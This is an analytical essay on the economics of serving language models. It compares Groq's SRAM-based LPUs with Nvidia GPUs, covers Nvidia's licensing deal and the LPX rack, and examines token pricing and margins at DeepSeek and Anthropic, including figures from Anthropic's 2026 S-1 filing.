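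An estimate on 01.me from the same period was more favorable to Groq. It divided the price of the chips running Llama 2 70B by the tokens they produce per second. For 128 users, Groq came to about $10 per token per second if each LPU cost $1,000, compared with $70 for H100s bought at $30,000 each. With the H100s valued at an estimated manufacturing cost of $2,000 each, their figure fell to $4.70, below Groq's.

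That estimate leaves out servers and electricity. It also assumes that all 128 users would still get 500 tokens per second, or 64,000 in total from 652 chips. That total is at least eight times the output that SemiAnalysis's parts comparison implies for an only slightly smaller system. The two estimates differ mainly in how many people Groq could serve at full speed, which outsiders could not measure.

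### Groq's side of the argument

Groq doesn't appear to have answered the article directly, but The Next Platform's *The Battle Begins For AI Inference Compute In The Datacenter* reports that it claimed ten times the speed of GPUs at a tenth of the cost. Groq based the claim on 576 LPUs running Llama 2 70B at 315 tokens per second. Ross said that a typical Nvidia server reached 10 to 30 at best.

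The speed claim fits the speeds customers got. Artificial Analysis measured a median of 241 tokens per second from Groq on that model and about 18 from Microsoft's cloud. But a cloud provider that fills its batches is choosing slower speeds, so the gap doesn't show how fast a GPU server can go. The Next Platform suspected that the cost claim compared the prices of online services, not the cost of the systems behind them. It regarded the services run by Groq and similar chip makers as loss leaders for selling hardware.

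In a July 2025 interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Groq CEO Jonathan Ross* (2025), Ross said that Groq's electricity cost per token was about a third that of GPUs, because its chips don't have to fetch data from external memory. He also said that every workload covered its operating costs and that the hardware paid for itself in two to four years.

The electricity claim can't be right for GPUs with full batches. Two H100s, rated at 700 watts each, use about 0.56 joules per token when they produce 2,500 tokens per second. Groq's 576-chip system, running at its rated power, would have to produce more than 600,000 tokens per second to use a third as much energy per token. That is about ten times the generous figure on 01.me. Groq could have had an advantage over GPUs serving very few users.

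Ross's account in 2026, after joining Nvidia, is much closer to SemiAnalysis's. In *An endless demand for compute*, Ross said that GPUs with very large batches give the lowest cost per token, and that LPUs are usually the better deal for fast generation. Ross also argued that a mixture of experts suits the LPU, because a chip that reads experts from external memory may need hundreds of requests to make the reads worthwhile, while an LPU may need only ten. This is right about memory reads, but with a small batch the cost of hundreds of chips is still spread over few requests.

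At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, Ross was more candid about the old business. He admitted that Groq "didn't have the throughput" to supply its customers and could not run large models (*Jonathan Ross on AI Chips*, 2026). Nvidia sells both kinds of chip, so Ross now has a commercial reason to describe them as complementary. Still, his account supports the main conclusion of the 2024 article.

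### The deal with Nvidia

Patel and Nishball thought Groq's economics could change significantly with a 4-nanometer chip, which they expected in the second half of 2025. Groq designed the chip to be made at a Samsung factory in Texas, but it never shipped. According to Patel and colleagues, the links between chips could not reach their advertised speed and the design malfunctioned. This was a serious fault because Groq's system spreads one model over hundreds of chips.

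Groq meanwhile began connecting its LPUs to Nvidia's GPUs. In *Leaving Google, Founding Groq & Building the Future of AI* (2026), Ross recalled asking Nvidia's Jensen Huang for about 100,000 GPUs to deploy alongside the LPUs. Huang preferred to offer the combination to all of Nvidia's customers. Nvidia paid Groq about three weeks after the two companies first discussed a deal.

In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire most of its team. Patel and colleagues consider this effectively an acquisition, and believe antitrust regulators would probably have blocked a formal one. Groq still exists as a company. Downing (2026) reports in *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* that the engineers accuse the board of keeping billions from other shareholders, and that Groq now plans to deploy Nvidia's version of its technology.

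The $20 billion is weak evidence of whether Groq's original service made money, because Nvidia was buying a part for a larger system and also gained a way around its supply limits. Samsung makes the new LPUs, and they need no HBM, so Nvidia can produce them without using its scarce allocations of HBM and TSMC capacity.

### Splitting decode between two kinds of chip

Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX is a rack of 256 third-generation LPUs. Each LPU has 500 megabytes of SRAM, so one rack has 128 gigabytes, nearly as much as the eight racks that served Mixtral combined. Customers add LPX racks to racks of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. The GPUs handle prefill and share decode with the LPUs.

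The work is divided between GPUs and LPUs according to the two main parts of each model layer, attention and the feed-forward network. Attention uses earlier tokens in the conversation, so it has to read the KV cache, which grows with every user and every token. The feed-forward network, which is made up of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, uses only fixed weights and the current token. Patel and colleagues explain that the GPUs therefore run attention, with their large HBM free for the KV cache, while the LPUs hold the experts in fast SRAM and run them on a fixed schedule.

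Every token travels from the GPUs to the LPUs and back in each layer. Ross gives the example of a model with about 40 layers, which needs about 40 round trips per token. To hide the delay, the system splits the batch into smaller groups and computes attention for one group while the LPUs process another.

This arrangement addresses the weakness of the 2024 system, where weights and KV cache competed for the same SRAM. It also allows larger batches, so each expert processes more tokens at a time. Patel and colleagues describe an alternative in which the LPUs run the draft model for speculative decoding.

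SRAM is still expensive, though. At 8 bits per weight, the smallest format the new LPU supports, a trillion-parameter model would fill nearly eight LPX racks. ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA* calls LPX "not a low-cost solution" for the largest models. When an audience member at GTC suggested that LPX racks were cheaper than GPU racks and could serve every workload, Ross disagreed, citing the amount of silicon in the LPX racks.

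Wheatley (2026), in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*, reports that Artificial Analysis measured a record 3,400 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B with a context of 100,000 tokens. That is about seven times as fast as Groq's Mixtral service. But Gemma's weights would take up only a quarter of a rack at 8 bits, so the result is weak evidence of speed or cost on a model thirty times as large.

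### What customers pay for speed

In its 2024 article, SemiAnalysis reported that companies selling model access saw no market for faster answers at ten times the price. It expected GPU-based providers to introduce fast services once AI agents became popular. Anthropic later introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, charging six times the normal price for a promised 2.5 times the speed.

SemiAnalysis became a heavy user of fast mode, which accounted for 80 percent of its AI spending in April 2026. That spending peaked at an annual rate of $10 million. Many of its engineers refused to move to the newer Opus 4.7 because it had no fast mode. They kept paying even as the service got worse. Xie and colleagues found that fast mode had slowed from more than 100 to about 70 tokens per second, while standard mode stayed at about 40, so fast mode was only 1.75 times as fast. SemiAnalysis, a research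 firm with a large AI budget, is hardly a typical customer, but it was spending real money on a product that barely existed two years earlier.

Xie and colleagues believe that fast mode is Anthropic's highest-margin product. SemiAnalysis itself estimates that a 2.5-fold gain in speed makes DeepSeek R1 cost about seven times as much to run, which gives some reason for doubt. If the same were true of Opus, charging six times as much would leave a slightly smaller percentage margin than standard mode, though far more profit per token. The slowdown to 1.75 times standard speed would have raised the margin if Anthropic used it to serve more people per chip.

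These sales changed SemiAnalysis's tone more than its view of costs. In March 2026, Patel and colleagues wrote that the premise of the 2024 article "remains unchanged": a standalone Groq system is uneconomical for serving tokens at scale, but its speed can command a large premium. In May, Xie and colleagues wrote that the firm had "historically been an SRAM machine hater" until the Nvidia deal.

The two statements are compatible, but the March one makes the original article sound more farsighted than it was. The article's conclusion about throughput has held up, and Ross now largely agrees with it, but the premium was only a forecast in 2024. Xie and colleagues also treat Nvidia's $20 billion as evidence that Groq was worth at least that much, but the price shows only what one very rich buyer was willing to pay.

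Stronger evidence for SRAM chips comes from OpenAI, which has committed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras. It uses Cerebras chips for its "Ultrafast" mode, which is meant to generate 750 tokens per second, according to the Chinese news service 财联社's *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026). GPUs can match the speed of Anthropic's fast mode, so its success doesn't prove that anyone needs an LPU.

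Nvidia projects that GPUs combined with LPX can earn ten times as much revenue per watt, but this depends on much higher prices, which it assumes will rise to $150 per million tokens for the fastest service. Ben Thompson, in *Groq*, argues that speed will stop mattering once agents work without a person waiting for them. Ross expects the opposite, because agents that call other agents spend their time waiting for tokens. In a data center for coding, Huang would give only about a quarter of the space to Groq's chips and the rest to GPUs.

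## Who earns a margin on tokens

Patel and Nishball argued in 2023 that serving an open model gave no advantage in itself, so a lasting margin on tokens had to come from something harder to copy. They suggested distribution (an existing channel to customers), fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data), guarantees about the handling of customers' data, enough traffic to fill large batches, and a model better than the free ones.

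The following May, Patel and Nishball (2024) took the distribution argument further in *OpenAI Is Doomed?*. More than 65 percent of the Fortune 500 used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, so OpenAI could lose business if Microsoft promoted its own models instead. Meta was also about to release a free model that Patel and Nishball expected to match GPT-4. They said they were playing devil's advocate and did not believe that OpenAI was doomed.

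### Price differences among sellers of the same model

Aaron Scher's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) found that prices for the same open model differed noticeably between sellers, whereas sellers of a commodity should all charge about the same. The prices date from around the end of 2024 and are calculated for three input tokens to every output token.

| Model | Sellers' lowest price | Median | Highest |
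|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | $0.20 | $0.70 | $2.90 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $0.90 | $3.50 | $9.50 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | $0.60 | Not given | $3.00 |

Some of the spread reflects differences in speed, context length, reliability and whether the seller quantizes the model. But Scher found that the cheaper sellers of some models were no slower than the expensive ones. Amazon charged $2.86 for Llama 3 70B and $0.72 for Llama 3.1 70B, a newer model of the same size. Serving costs can hardly explain that fourfold gap. Either some customers hadn't bothered to switch, or almost nobody was paying the higher price. List prices don't show how much each seller sells.

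The lowest prices behaved much more like commodity prices. For dense models, the lowest price was close to $0.03 plus $0.02 for every ten billion parameters. This suggests that competition had pushed the cheapest sellers' prices close to their costs, or below them, since Scher warns that some may have accepted losses to gain customers.

The commodity claim therefore holds for buyers who shop on price. Many companies apparently don't, perhaps because they already have a contract with Amazon or Microsoft, the distribution advantage that Patel and Nishball described. Their claim about pure serving companies now looks too strong. SemiAnalysis's own *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reports that margins are widening at Fireworks, Baseten and Fal, which mostly serve models they did not train. It gives no figures for the three companies, but good serving software is evidently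 harder to copy than the 2023 article assumed.

### DeepSeek's estimated margin

DeepSeek was an early example of a company that could apparently undercut everyone and still profit. In May 2024 it released DeepSeek V2, a mixture-of-experts model with 236 billion parameters, of which each token uses 21 billion. The model's new form of attention shrinks the KV cache, which allows larger batches. DeepSeek said that a server with eight H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, could generate more than 50,000 tokens per second at its peak.

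Patel and Nishball turned this into an hourly margin. Their revenue figure implies a price of $0.28 per million output tokens:

- Revenue: 50,000 × 3,600 × $0.28 / 1,000,000 = $50.40 an hour.
- Cost of the server in China: about $15 an hour.
- Gross profit: $35.40 an hour, or 70 percent of revenue.

This assumes that the server runs at its peak all day, and Patel and Nishball acknowledged that no real server does. At half the peak the margin falls to 40 percent, and at about 14,900 tokens per second it disappears. The calculation leaves out prompts, but including them would change little. DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens and claimed that a server processing only prompts could handle 100,000 tokens per second, which would also earn $50.40 an hour.

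In March 2025 DeepSeek published figures for one day of serving its later models, V3 and R1. It used an average of 227 servers, each with eight H800s. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, each server cost $16 an hour, close to SemiAnalysis's estimate, and the total for the day was $87,072. The servers processed 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. At R1's full prices, these tokens would have brought in $562,027. DeepSeek reported this as a profit of 545 percent of cost, which is equivalent to 85 percent of revenue.

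DeepSeek said that its revenue was much lower. Its website and app were free, V3 was cheaper than R1, and customers got discounts at night. V3's prices were about half of R1's, so charging V3's prices for all tokens would have reduced the margin to about 69 percent. If half the tokens had also gone to free users, the margin would have been about 38 percent. The $87,072 cost was also lower because DeepSeek moved servers to research when demand was low and didn't charge those hours to inference. That figure excludes staff and training.

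Still, DeepSeek needed only about 15.5 percent of the theoretical revenue to cover its server rent, so its paid service was very likely profitable. The result gives less support to the 2024 estimate. Servers generating answers averaged about 14,800 tokens per second in 2025, which at V2's price would barely have covered $15 an hour. The comparison is rough because R1 is a larger model, but DeepSeek also charged nearly eight times as much for R1's output as for V2's.

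### The argument that model makers now capture the profit

By May 2026 SemiAnalysis had reversed its view of the industry. Nishball and colleagues wrote that suppliers of chips, power and memory had captured all the value from 2023 to 2025, while companies that sold tokens were known for bad margins. They said the AI labs were now capturing that value, and estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38 percent to over 70 percent since the start of the year, while its annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to more than $44 billion.

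A company spends 62 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving at a 38 percent margin, and 30 cents at a 70 percent margin. Nishball and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to cheaper serving. In their benchmark, the best configuration of Nvidia's GB300 produced about 17 times as many tokens per GPU as the best H100 configuration with 8-bit numbers and cost about 70 percent more to own, so each token cost about a tenth as much. Software alone raised the output of one B300 from about 1,000 to 14,000 tokens per second.

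A lab's costs don't fall that fast, because it still uses older chips and tends to introduce larger models. It may also pass on some of the savings. Anthropic cut the list price of its Opus models by two-thirds in November 2025, and Nishball and colleagues believe its margin on Opus rose anyway.

SemiAnalysis is less clear about what happened to prices overall. In one passage, it says the average price per million tokens has "fallen dramatically" because agents reuse so much cached input. In another, it says Anthropic's average price has risen because customers moved from the cheaper Sonnet models to Opus. Both could be true for different periods or mixes of work. But if the average price fell, serving costs must have fallen enough to offset the lower price and still increase the margin.

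They also gave two reasons why competition would not erase the gains. Customers would keep paying for the best model, since open ones were noticeably worse at real work. No lab had enough chips to serve the whole market, so none could take all of a rival's customers by cutting prices. They thought the age of low margins for leading labs was over for good.

### The price of an Opus token

Opus 4.7 had list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but Nishball and colleagues estimated that the average token in agentic work sold for $0.99 per million. The gap comes from the cache. Anthropic charges only $0.50 per million for input it has already processed, which is most of what an agent sends. SemiAnalysis's own use of Claude Code had about 300 input tokens for each output token, and more than 90 percent of the input came from the cache. A hit rate of 91 percent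 reproduces the estimate:

average price = (300 × (0.91 × $0.50 + 0.09 × $5) + 1 × $25) / 301 ≈ $0.99

Of the average price of $0.99 per million tokens, cached input and new input each account for about $0.45, and output for only $0.08. Without the cache discount, the same work would cost $5.07 per million. A customer who sends three new tokens for each one received would pay $10 per million, so the $0.99 applies to only one kind of work. A low average price also doesn't necessarily mean a low margin, because the cached tokens that bring down the average also cost little to serve.

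The discount for cached input also affects the comparison with open models. Nishball and colleagues note that Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model priced at $0.95 for input and $4 for output, has put very little pressure on Opus. Opus costs more than five times as much at list prices. But if a seller of Kimi gave no such discount, the same agentic work would cost $0.96 per million tokens, almost as much as on Opus. A discount would restore much of the gap.

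### What could reduce the margins

A lab that stops improving its models can lose its pricing power within months. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, writes that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A margin that excludes training therefore leaves out a cost Anthropic must keep paying to earn that margin. Lorica also expects better open models to push prices down, because companies will be able to use them for at least some of their work.

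There is some evidence of pressure on prices, though the effect has been small so far. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 3.4 percent of what third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been. Quarterly growth slowed more sharply, from 144 percent to 47 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames this partly on users' dislike of several Opus releases and on a strong competing model from OpenAI.

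Subscriptions complicate the calculation because customers pay a flat fee. At $0.99 per million tokens, a $100 monthly subscription would pay for about 100 million tokens. If Anthropic's margin at that price is 70 percent, a million tokens cost it about $0.30 to serve, so it loses money on a subscriber who uses more than about 340 million a month. SemiAnalysis's employees average just under 5 billion. Few customers use that much, and labs limit what subscribers can do, but heavy users could still be much less profitable than the $0.99 estimate suggests.

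Suppliers could also take a larger share. Nishball and colleagues report that one-year H100 rents had risen 40 percent from their low in October 2025 and that memory prices had gone up sixfold in a year. They think Nvidia could raise the price of its new Rubin servers by about 40 percent without losing demand. A cloud company needs to charge about $4.92 an hour for a Rubin GPU, while a customer who values it by computing power might pay up to $12.25. The labs' high margins therefore depend partly on Nvidia charging less than it could, which Nishball and colleagues call puzzling.

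### What Anthropic's filings confirm

Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. A week later, its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter figures. The revenue and operating results below are from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The compute expense is calculated from the first-half total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and the ratios of revenue to compute published by Sacra.

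| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Share of revenue left | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | 28% | −$1.67 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | 52% | $0.97 billion |
| Third quarter | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | 42% | −$0.57 billion |

The share left after compute is not a gross margin, which subtracts only the cost of providing the service that customers paid for. The compute expense also covers training new models, as Lorica notes, and presumably serving people who use Claude for free. Sacra also warns that the ratio does not establish a gross margin.

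It does set a lower limit of 52 percent on the inference margin in the second quarter, if compute is the only cost of serving. A margin of 70 percent would mean that serving took about $3.5 billion of that quarter's compute, leaving $2.1 billion for training, research and perhaps free users. That split is plausible, but so are others. The rise from 28 to 52 percent also fits SemiAnalysis's account, although part of it would have happened without cheaper serving because Anthropic spread its training costs over much more revenue.

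Other published margins differ widely. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated before the public filing that Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin was about 44 percent. Anthropic had a larger share of its revenue left after paying for all compute, so the estimate was too low unless it included other costs. Palazzolo's headline, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives a figure about twice as high. An 85 percent margin must exclude most of the compute bill. If it applied to the second quarter, serving would have accounted for less than a third of that bill.

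Sales through other companies' clouds also make the margin uncertain. Amazon, Google and Microsoft handled 48 percent of Anthropic's first-half revenue. If they keep a commission, counting it as a cost of revenue gives a lower margin than counting it as a marketing expense or ignoring it. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complain that the filing does not reveal how much Anthropic pays each of these companies or earns through it. The filing also omits the number of tokens sold and the revenue and cost per token. Without those figures, outsiders cannot check the $0.99 price or the cost behind it.

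The third quarter is harder to reconcile with the prediction that margins would keep rising. Anthropic attributed its operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. If the short-term compute cost about 50 percent more than comparable long-term capacity, that alone would explain the drop in margin from 52 to 42 percent. A chip shortage may stop labs from undercutting one another, as SemiAnalysis argued, but it also makes chips more expensive.

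Anthropic hopes to replace this compute with cheaper long-term capacity, and has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion of this is due by the end of September 2027. If that were the whole year's compute expense, Anthropic would need about $145 billion in revenue to keep compute at the same share of revenue as in the second quarter. This is more than twice its third-quarter pace, though a payment and the matching expense can fall in different years. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that has leased its planes in advance and has to fill the seats. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, adds that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

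### The forecast of a $1 billion profit

SemiAnalysis also made a prediction that can be checked against the filing. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026), published on July 8, 2026, predicts a profit of more than $1 billion for the third quarter, which had begun a week earlier. Anthropic's $974 million operating profit in the second quarter therefore doesn't show that the prediction was nearly right. The article's free introduction doesn't define profit, and whether the prediction is right depends on the definition.

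| Measure of third-quarter profit | Result | Over $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | −$0.57 billion | No |
| Operating profit before the donation charge | About $1.4 billion | Yes |
| Adjusted operating profit, also before stock-based pay | About $2.5 billion | Yes |
| Net profit | −$23.3 billion | No |

The two middle figures are calculations. The adjusted one uses the 15 percent margin that Nolan reports from the amended filing. Mowshowitz cites an earlier Bloomberg figure of 11 percent, which would give about $1.8 billion, still above the forecast. Most of the net loss came from an accounting charge, because investors' convertible notes became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose.

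If the forecast was for operating profit in the ordinary sense, it missed by more than $1.5 billion. The donation charge was larger than that gap and has little to do with the economics of tokens, so an investor interested in the underlying business would have found the forecast roughly right. But it would be too generous to call the forecast confirmed without knowing which measure SemiAnalysis used.

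The forecast came from the Tokenomics Model, which SemiAnalysis sells to investors and companies. Brookhart and colleagues say the model is built up from estimates for each product, price tier and type of customer, and that a Wall Street Journal article on Anthropic's finances "confirmed the accuracy" of the team's work. They make this claim in an article that promotes the model, and SemiAnalysis chose the comparison. If the model matched Anthropic's company-wide results, that would support its estimates of total sales and spending, but it could still divide compute wrongly between training and serving.
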